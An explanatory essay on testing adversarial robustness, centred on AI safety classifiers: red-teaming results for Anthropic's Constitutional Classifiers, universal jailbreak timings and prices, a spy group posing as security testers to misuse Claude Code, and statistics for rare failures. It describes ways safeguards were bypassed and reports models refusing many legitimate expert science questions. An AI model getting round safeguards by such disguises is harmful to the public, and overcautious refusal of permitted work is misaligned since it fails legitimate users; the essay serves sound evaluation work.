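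Researchers responded with advice on how to test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist of common flaws. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined 13 defences that their designers had already tested for robustness. The researchers looked through each paper for reasons the defence might still fail, then designed attacks for that defence. They were mainly judging the original tests, and they accept that some of the techniques may improve robustness. But when a defence fails a stronger test, its designers can no longer rely on the earlier result.

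The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections (instructions hidden in material a model reads). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the 2019 complaint that researchers often measure robustness badly. Its own test uses a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings. A standard set makes papers easier to compare, but it can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence, because designers know in advance which attacks the set contains.

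### Signs of a weak test

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes tests without adaptive adversaries as being of very limited use, and says that good evaluators try to break a defence instead of supporting its claims. Most readers can't repeat a test, but they can look for signs that the attack was weak. Several of the signs below come from a later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), which applies the 2019 checklist to its own defence.

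- The testers used only attacks that existed before the detector did, or only those on which its designers had trained it.
- Attacks designed for this detector did no better than general ones. An informed attacker can always fall back on the general ones, so the designed attacks must have been poor.
- The miss rate stayed flat however much freedom the attackers had. With enough freedom, an attacker could copy a genuine input exactly, so the rate should eventually rise.
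- The miss rate was still rising when the test ended, so a larger budget would probably have found more misses.
- The report gives one average for all types of attack.
- The report gives no false-alarm rate, or gives one from a different threshold.
- The report doesn't say who the attackers were, how long they worked or what feedback they got.

A test can also leave out a whole route of attack. Someone facing a remote identity check can bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the system. FIDO's rules require the manufacturer to document its protection against this, and the laboratory checks the documents but doesn't have to attempt the attack. Ngan and colleagues state that they also left out such attacks.

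A test with none of these signs may still be weak. According to the 2019 guidelines, some completely ineffective defences could probably satisfy the whole checklist, while some of the strongest defences known at the time did not.

### Does worst-case testing exaggerate the danger?

An attack can be too strong to be realistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack as a security problem should give at least one convincing example of a real system that somebody might have reason to attack that way. A bank gains little from resisting an attacker who has the complete code of its signature checker if thieves can steal signed cheques from the post.

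The worst-type rate can also overstate how often ordinary attackers succeed. The standard says that attackers who know less than the laboratory, and choose their fakes at random or because they are easy to make, will succeed less often. In the example with three fakes, attackers who chose at random would get past system A 8% of the time, not 23%.

But attackers learn from their own successes and from each other. A's miss rate would be 15.5% if half of them knew about the mask and the rest still chose at random, and 23% if they all knew. How fast that happens depends on how easily one person can use another's discovery. A calligrapher can't easily pass on her skill, but if an expert spends months finding a wording that gets past a text filter, anyone who reads it can copy it in seconds. The European scheme for rating attacks allows for this by scoring the effort of finding an attack separately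 from the effort of carrying it out.

The worst case therefore predicts future performance better for text filters than for signatures. For signatures, an average over forgers, weighted by how active they are, may remain more accurate.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* concerns which limits to place on the adversary, and it accepts that researchers should also consider future threats. Worst-case testing measures how well the adversary can do within those limits. A sensible tester can set realistic limits on the attacker's knowledge, money and access, then assume the attacker does as well as possible within them.

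### What a report should state

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. In an illustration from the standard, a face or fingerprint system accepts no fakes, but only because it also rejects 65% of genuine users. When the threshold is set to reject only 1% of genuine users, the system accepts 41% of fakes. The standard also forbids reporting a fake detector's two error rates as a single combined figure.

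At a minimum, a report should state the threat model, the attackers' budget, the miss rate for each type of attack and the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. For a program that checks signatures on cheques, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The forgers want one cheque to clear. They have a photo of a genuine signature, know how the program works, and learn only whether it accepts each attempt. They planned their attacks after the designers had fixed the program and its threshold. |
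| Budget | Ten experienced forgers, each with 40 hours, $500 and five attempts per account |
| Miss rate by type of attack | Freehand copies 3%, traced copies 12%, from 400 attempts of each |
| False-alarm rate at the same threshold | 2% of 2,000 genuine signatures |

If the attempts are independent, these figures give a forger who traces about a 47% chance of getting at least one of five cheques accepted. A bank could use this estimate to decide whether to allow five attempts.

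## How well do AI safety classifiers hold up against people who disguise harmful requests?

A safety classifier can screen a user's request, the model's answer, or both together. A classifier that reads only the request has to predict what the answer will contain. Reading only the answer lets it catch harmful instructions even when the request seems innocent, but it can miss an answer whose meaning depends on the request. AI companies usually also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, so a disguised request has to get past both the model and the classifier.

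The best-documented tests are those of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which appeared in 2025 and were followed by a successor in January 2026. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, chose the questions and decided what counted as a success. Outside tests cover more companies but give less detail.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

The hardest cases for a safety classifier are harmless questions about dangerous subjects. A student revising for an exam, a factory's safety officer and someone planning a poisoning may all use much the same words to ask how a toxic chemical behaves. Anthropic taught its classifiers the difference by having a language model write example conversations about both the permitted and the forbidden topics in its rules. Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted examples improved robustness by over 40%. These examples help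 even though none of them is an attack, because a classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false alarms down, which lets more attacks through.

Developers can measure false alarms on a sample of real conversations or on harmless questions they expect to be difficult to classify. The two methods gave very different results for the 2025 classifiers.

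| What the classifiers screened | Additional refusals or false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | 0.38% |
| 1,000 conversations about chemistry from a public collection | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for AI models | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26% |

The rate on real conversations is low mainly because few people ask a chatbot about advanced chemistry. If one conversation in 1,000 were as difficult as the GPQA questions, and the classifiers blocked 26% of those, that would add only 0.026 percentage points to the rate on real conversations. Anthropic could therefore turn away a quarter of its expert chemists with little effect on that rate. The GPQA rate overstates how often the classifiers would block most customers, since few of them ask one graduate-level question after another.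 A company needs the rate on real conversations to estimate how many customers the classifiers will frustrate, and the GPQA rate to judge whether chemists can use its product at all.

The 0.38% is also imprecise. It amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic notes that the increase wasn't statistically significant.

Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on the exam questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some false alarms came from the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. Expert questions still cause refusals. SecureBio, which tests AI models' knowledge of biology, reports that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in its tests of human pathology and molecular biology. The models' training, rather than a classifier, could have caused these refusals, and some of the questions may concern knowledge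 that the developers meant to withhold.

### A robust prototype and a usable version

For the main test in 2025, Anthropic recruited red teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if a grading model gave it at least half the average score of an unguarded model's answers. Anthropic described the system's design to the participants and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

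Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over two months, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's were counted, no report covered more than five questions, and no participant covered more than six across all their reports.

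But the prototype the red teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a chatbot any company could sell. The 0.38% false alarm rate belongs to a later version that covered only chemical weapons and that these red teamers never attacked. The two results therefore don't show that a single system was both robust and had few false alarms.

Anthropic tested the later version on thousands of computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers set the thresholds to catch as many attacks in their collection as possible within fixed limits on false alarms. That probably makes the 4.4% too low, because an operator can't tune a threshold on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

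The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the red teamers' own prompts against the prototype:

| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The model's training to refuse | 14% |
| The same, plus a classifier for requests | 2% |
| The same, plus classifiers for requests and answers | 0.5% |

Without classifiers, 14% of the attacks written by people succeeded, compared with 86% of the computer-generated ones. The gap arose partly because the researchers had dropped every generated attack that failed against an unguarded model but had kept people's failed attempts. People had also often changed the meaning of a question while disguising it, which is probably why even the unguarded model gave so few harmful answers. In both tests, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

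Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers. Long answers earned points without being very useful, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that the scoring had been the weakest part of the setup. One report seemed to answer all ten questions, but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this report, which is reasonable in a test of classifiers, though a real attacker would still have had the answers.

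### A week of public attacks

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone spend a week trying to make a model guarded by safety classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody got it to answer all eight. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one.

Anthropic estimates that the 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours attacking the classifiers. The total for all 13,960 users is more than 10,000 hours. Including the users who passed no questions therefore makes robustness, measured in hours per successful attack, nearly three times as high.

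The participants had some advantages over real attackers. A program told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as it found them. But real attackers have more than a week and don't have to report what worked.

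The public challenge and the earlier programme differed in their questions, feedback and, apparently, thresholds, so comparing them can't show exactly how much lowering the false-alarm rate reduced robustness. But a later system did not repeat the prototype's clean result.

### Screening the request and the answer together

Further red teaming revealed attacks that disguised requests to exploit the fact that requests and answers were inspected separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two of these disguises cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult GPQA questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Because the drop varied so much, the researchers worried that someone might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

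Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then reads the answer alongside it as the answer appears. In their tests, this roughly halved the number of serious attacks found per query but made screening about 50% more expensive. To reduce costs, they put another classifier in front, which passed only about a tenth of the traffic on to the exchange classifier.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it calculates internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange is. This takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already calculated the activations. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't cause the probe to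 flag an exchange.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers had more similar scores, and combining them helped less. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 of the exchanges the classifier checked ended in a refusal.

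The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did, even though the researchers had set both to the same false-alarm rate on everyday conversations. The traffic figure doesn't show this weakness. The researchers don't report how often the final system flags such requests, although the 2025 classifiers worked less well for chemists than for any other customers.

### How much better is the successor?

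The researchers paid red teamers to attack four systems. They called an attack high-risk if it got a system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Queries by red teamers | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, newer version | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
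| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost of screening has fallen greatly. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the general public, Anthropic estimates that screening now adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The fall in refusals is smaller than the summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a different model, a different set of rules and a small sample. Compared with the newer version of the 2025 design in the table, refusals fell by about a third. They were lower still in the two intermediate systems. The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper counts refusals among all queries. This makes little difference to the rate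 as long as harmful requests are rare.

The final system may well be more robust than the 2025 design, but this is uncertain. If it were no better, red teamers would have found 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test conditions also changed for the two-stage systems. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably make the final system look worse than it would have under the old conditions.

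### What the success criterion leaves out

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. No attack drew answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's, or even half as detailed. But several things that would matter to an attacker don't count against the system under this criterion.

The one high-risk attack must have produced answers to six or seven of the eight questions. The table omits attacks that produced answers to five or fewer, although two attacks that each covered five could together cover all eight. An expert may need only one of these omitted attacks. In the 2025 programme, Sharma and colleagues combined each participant's reports, but not the reports of different people.

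Answers with less than half the expected detail don't count either. The grading model compares each answer with what an unguarded model would have produced, and it can make the same mistakes as other automated judges.

Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model to justify the focus on complete sets of answers. In it, an attacker needs many steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A safeguard that fails on most steps could therefore still stop most novices. But the attacker still gets partial information on the steps without detailed answers, and can look for what is missing in a textbook or ask another company's model.

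The total of 1,736 hours is also weak evidence of what one determined person could do. In the 2025 programme, active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 each. The only universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, so a programme in which most people give up after a few days may never produce one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

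### How long experts need

Some of the best independent evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The report measures how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The experts had found one for every system they tested, and the answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

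For questions about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model and more than seven hours to defeat another released six months later. They used a publicly known attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, and gives Anthropic's classifiers as an example. The comparison rests on two models and a few skilled people, so a different team might have found a much larger or smaller gap.

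Strong protection in one subject is weak evidence of protection in others. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the same model took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Part of the reason is that companies build some safeguards for a single subject. More capable models don't necessarily resist attacks better either. In the institute's data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

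Later attacks have also succeeded. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to find an attack on the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The attack worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was better.

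These hours seem to conflict with the 1,736 hours in which nobody fully defeated Anthropic's final system, but the systems, subjects and people all differ. A specialist who breaks safeguards for a living achieves far more in an hour than a typical participant in a public programme, just as a few trained forgers were more dangerous than dozens of untrained ones.

### The price of a jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measures robustness by the estimated amount of money needed to find a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. In July 2026, the group reported results from several hundred thousand prompts, which a program had assembled from known techniques and sent to four models.

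| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

FAR.AI's three-quarters requirement is easier to meet than Anthropic's requirement of all eight questions, so the failure to find any attack on two models is more impressive. But the program mostly represents a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from earlier results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also warns that it tested only a selection of attacks, so spending $14,000 would not guarantee a successful attack on the two strongest models.

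The results also cover each developer's safeguards as a whole, so they can't show how much the classifiers contributed. A company can also raise the price by refusing more harmless requests, so the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic would probably have done very well on this measure.

The best safeguards offer less protection when those on other models are cheap to get around. Someone who can't get an answer from Claude Fable 5 may get it from Grok 4.5 for the price of a meal. Strong safeguards on one model still help if it has dangerous knowledge that the others lack.

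### When the traffic changes

A classifier's error rates can change after testing, even if the classifier itself doesn't, because topics and slang shift and a product may attract new kinds of user. In a mild example, Anthropic's researchers set the exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it then refused 0.038% of real traffic. The rate fell in this case, but a company with more chemists among its customers could find that it rises.

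Companies may not notice when a safety classifier becomes less accurate. Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% goes undetected until someone checks the classifier's decisions against the right answers. That may take days or weeks.

Leong instead monitors the scores themselves. A program compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set. For each possible score, it calculates what share of each set lies at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares is too big. In trials with an artificial change in the traffic, the program detected the change in about 87% of cases. With the 100-score window, the alarm came about 40 inputs after the change.

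However, the artificial change was drastic, because the reference set contained harmless prompts and the new material was mostly harmful. The trials therefore show that the program detects changes in the scores, but not that it detects when the classifier gets worse. It also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on traffic as varied as a real product's, unless Leong recalibrated it.

Monitoring the distribution of scores is unlikely to reveal a small group of skilled attackers. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, changing all ten scores moves the share above any threshold by at most 0.001 percentage points. A skilled disguise also makes a harmful request score like a harmless one, so the distribution would look normal. Monitoring is more useful for noticing changes among ordinary users, which helps keep the false-alarm rate under control.

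Leong found that three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, returned no valid score in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens, because they used up the limit before giving one. If the software records a default score when this happens, a company could believe it is screening every exchange when it is screening none.

### Spies who posed as security testers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators reportedly disguised their purpose by posing as employees of a legitimate cybersecurity firm who were testing their clients' defences.

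Anthropic said it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. By its account, the sustained activity eventually exposed the operators, but their pretence had worked long enough for them to start the campaign. This wasn't a test of the classifiers described above, which concern weapons, not hacking.

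Companies hire people to attack their own systems, and these testers need the same technical help as spies. Their work is legitimate because the system's owner has permitted it, but users can only claim that permission in a request, not prove it. In many cases, the total variation distance between single requests from testers and from spies may therefore be close to zero, so that no threshold can separate them.

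A long series of requests gives better evidence than a single one, because a spy posing as a security tester eventually has to do things that a real tester wouldn't. But by the time the pattern is clear, the spy may already have done some damage. An AI company could act sooner if, before allowing the most dangerous kinds of help, it asked for proof that the target's owner had agreed to the test.

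## What can a test say about adversaries who did not take part in it?

No test can include everyone who will later attack a product. The spies who posed as security testers did not take part in Anthropic's red teaming, and a bank can't include next year's forgers in a trial. Testers have to draw conclusions about unseen attacks from the ones they saw, which is hardest when every attack in the test failed.

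### When every attack fails

Suppose a detector stops all 1,000 attempts in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a rare success may simply not have happened yet. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

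A detector with a miss rate above 0.3% would let at least one attempt through in more than 95% of tests with 1,000 attempts. If a detector misses none of *n* attempts, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also applies to time. If a red team spends 3,000 hours without a success, and its chance of success is roughly the same in each hour, the limit is one success per 1,000 hours.

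But attempts by the same person are not independent. Suppose 20 testers made 50 attempts each. Someone who lacks the talent to forge a signature will probably fail all 50 times, so the last 40 failures add little information to the first ten. In the extreme case, where each person would either succeed within 50 attempts or never succeed, the test contains only 20 observations. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so up to about 14% of people like these testers might be able to get through. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 testers.

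A less extreme example shows how misleading the 0.3% can be. Suppose one person in ten succeeds on 5% of attempts and the other nine never succeed, so the average success rate is 0.5%. If 1,000 attempts were independent, each with a 0.5% chance of success, all of them would fail only 0.7% of the time. If 20 randomly chosen testers make 50 attempts each, all 1,000 attempts fail 14% of the time, usually because none of the 20 is a person who can succeed.

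None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2025 red teaming found a universal jailbreak that met the test's criteria. Treating each person as one independent observation gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed, or 16,000 in a million. The limit would be higher if the participants shared ideas, because their failures would not be independent.

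Both kinds of limit apply only to adversaries who resemble the test's participants. If 10,000 amateurs fail to forge a signature, the miss rate for a professional forger could still be anything. Outside experts found a universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's later systems after paid participants had failed to find one. The opposite inference is safer. If skilled attackers with plenty of time and information all fail, less skilled ones probably will too, unless somebody gives them a better attack.

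### Trying again and again

An adversary with a 0.1% chance of success per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries. If the chance per try is 0.3%, the upper limit after 1,000 failures in a test, that rises to 95%. A test without successes is therefore reassuring mainly about adversaries who will make far fewer attempts than the testers did. An adversary with ten tries would have at most a 3% chance.

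These calculations assume that every target is equally hard. A target could be an account holder's signature or a particular harmful request. The table compares two invented cases with the same average success rate of 0.1% per try.

| Tries at each target | Targets that fall if all have a 0.1% chance per try | Targets that fall if one in 100 has a 10% chance and the rest none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
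| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

In the second case, persistence stops helping after a few dozen tries, because the attacker has already broken into the weak accounts and will never break into the others. A tester who measured only the average success rate and assumed that all accounts were equally vulnerable would overestimate the danger to most account holders.

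Unequal chances give no protection against an adversary who moves on to new targets. In general, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances of the separate tries. One try at each of 1,000 equally hard targets succeeds at least once with a probability of 63%. If ten of the 1,000 have a 10% chance and the rest none, the probability is 65%. Anyone who could recognise the ten weak ones would need only ten tries. Most of the danger comes from a few unusually weak targets, and a small test may not contain any of them.

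### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set would be. For each request, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did so once. A request that the model refuses every time in an ordinary test might still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and they found that such small probabilities follow a pattern.

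Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth most effective has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the most effective has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The tenth best of 1,000 requests is roughly as effective as the best of 100, so going from 100 requests to 1,000 reduced the exponent for the best request by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will reduce it by a third again. The best of 10,000 requests should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values in the test after taking logarithms twice. Extreme value theory predicts such a line under fairly general conditions.

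To check the forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer who relied on a single forecast could still be badly misled, because across all their settings the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

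More encouragingly, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests, including the many harmless failures. Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every request once. This chance could be high even when no single request reliably produced one. The forecast was wrong by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

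Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. Forecasts for the worst request in that test were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. However, the presence of a keyword doesn't show that the instructions would work.

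The forecasts were less accurate about which of two attackers would do better with a larger budget. The researchers compared a cheap language model that could write many requests with an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

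These results cover more attempts of the same kind. Both sets of requests came from the same source, and the simulated adversaries didn't learn from refusals. The larger set was also at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas companies process billions of requests a day. The method could help a company estimate what many ordinary attempts will do, but the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who invents a new disguise, because those attempts come from a different distribution.

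### From a red team to an estimate of risk

A developer who wants to release a model needs to know how much harm it is likely to cause, and an attack's success rate alone can't show that. The developer can present the reasoning in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following the UK Ministry of Defence, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

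*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer. It follows the five steps in *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2025. The developer first states which adversary and which harm the safeguards must stop, and then describes the safeguards. The third and fourth steps cover testing, both before and after release, and in the fifth the developer combines the evidence into an argument.

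The adversary in the example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need to make. Red teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each of them has gotten answered after a given time. The developer doesn't enforce bans during the test because they would interrupt the work. A separate team measures how long it takes to open a new account, and the developer adds that time to a red teamer's total whenever they would have been banned.

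The next part, which Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, converts time into risk. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of searching for jailbreaks. The model assumes that the novice ends up equally likely to succeed, only later:

chance of success with safeguards after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days = chance without safeguards after *r*/*Q* days.

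The safeguards reduce risk because some novices give up before then. Suppose ten novices try each year, and one in ten of those who persist long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 400 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unguarded model | 100 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Model with safeguards | 300 | 5% | 0.05 |

The guarded model adds 0.03 successes a year to the existing risk. The developer can multiply this by the expected damage per success and compare the result with a limit set in advance. Only one number in the table, the 200 extra days, came from the red team. If 10% of novices, rather than 5%, would persist for 300 days, the added risk would be 0.08 successes a year with the same red-team results.

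No red team can measure how long a would-be mass murderer is willing to work. The developer has to ask experts to estimate this, along with the number of attempts each year, their chances of success, and the damage.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Choosing requests that represent the dangerous project | Expert judgement |
| Timing the red team | Measurement |
| Adding time for bans | Measurement, with expert judgement about illegal methods that the team can't try |
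| Extending the results beyond the time tested | Extrapolation |
| Estimating how many novices try, how long they persist and how often they succeed | Expert judgement, partly informed by tests of the unguarded model |
| Comparing the added risk with the limit | Calculation |

Experts must also judge whether the model's simplifying assumptions, such as that attempts are independent, err on the safe side. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that choosing the cautious value at every step could raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

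A developer can use a test with strong adversaries to argue about weaker ones who did not take part. The developer hires red teamers with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them well for success and gives them at least the resources that a novice would have. If the red teamers need 200 days to defeat the safeguards, a novice working alone should need longer. However, once a model is public, far more people will attack it than any developer can hire, and one of them may post a universal jailbreak online that a novice can copy.

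The imaginary developer therefore keeps testing after release, lets the red team search for published jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of detecting danger. In a simulation with example figures, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. A month would be much too slow to prevent a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve that problem.

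The other large gap concerns experts who have laboratories. The safety case covers them only by claiming that the model can't raise the risk above the limit except by helping novices. The evidence for this claim is the judgment of expert assessors who reviewed tests of the model's abilities. If the assessors are wrong, the red team's 200 days don't help, because the developer has measured protection only against novices.

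### Which error rate does a court need?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific evidence for reliability and listed a method's known or potential error rate as one factor. A low rate isn't strictly required, and judges can weigh it against other factors. Sulner (2018), in *Critical Issues Affecting the Reliability and Admissibility of Handwriting Identification Opinion Evidence*, argues that judges and lawyers are still largely ineffective at keeping unreliable handwriting testimony out of court. Sulner, a document examiner for over 40 years, regards handwriting identification as a technical skill, not a science.

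The average error rate from a trial measures how often examiners like these make mistakes on material like this, but a court needs to know how likely one examiner is to be wrong about one signature. Suppose ten examiners judge the work of ten forgers, equally often in each combination, and the overall miss rate is 1%. That could mean that every examiner accepts 1% of every forger's work, or that one examiner accepts everything by one forger and nobody else ever errs. In the second situation, the miss rate is 100% in any case that involves that examiner and that forger. In Hammond's trial, all seven misleading opinions on forgeries came from one examiner's judgements of one forger, though they were a small share of the total.

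The examiner's own test record would be more relevant to the case, but it is usually short. If an examiner has judged 20 independent test forgeries without a mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is still 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 forgeries without a mistake, and it would still apply only to forgers like those in the tests. A court would therefore do best to hear both the imprecise figure for the witness and the more precise one from tests of other people, with an account of how the disputed signature differs from those in the trials.

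Disputed signatures may also be harder to judge than the average signature in a test, because crude forgeries are less likely to reach a courtroom. A bank clerk may reject them, or the forger may confess when challenged. I expect this filtering to matter less for old wills, because perhaps nobody examined them closely before the dispute.

Error rates also hold only if the examiner has suitable writing for comparison. Sulner wants exemplars that date from around the same time as the disputed writing and were not picked by somebody who denies having written it. In the *Almeciga* case, the expert called a signature forged after comparing it only with signatures supplied after the dispute began by the woman who denied signing. The judge excluded the opinion. No blind trial would have covered this, because researchers make sure that their exemplars were not written or chosen to mislead.

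### The Howard Hughes letters

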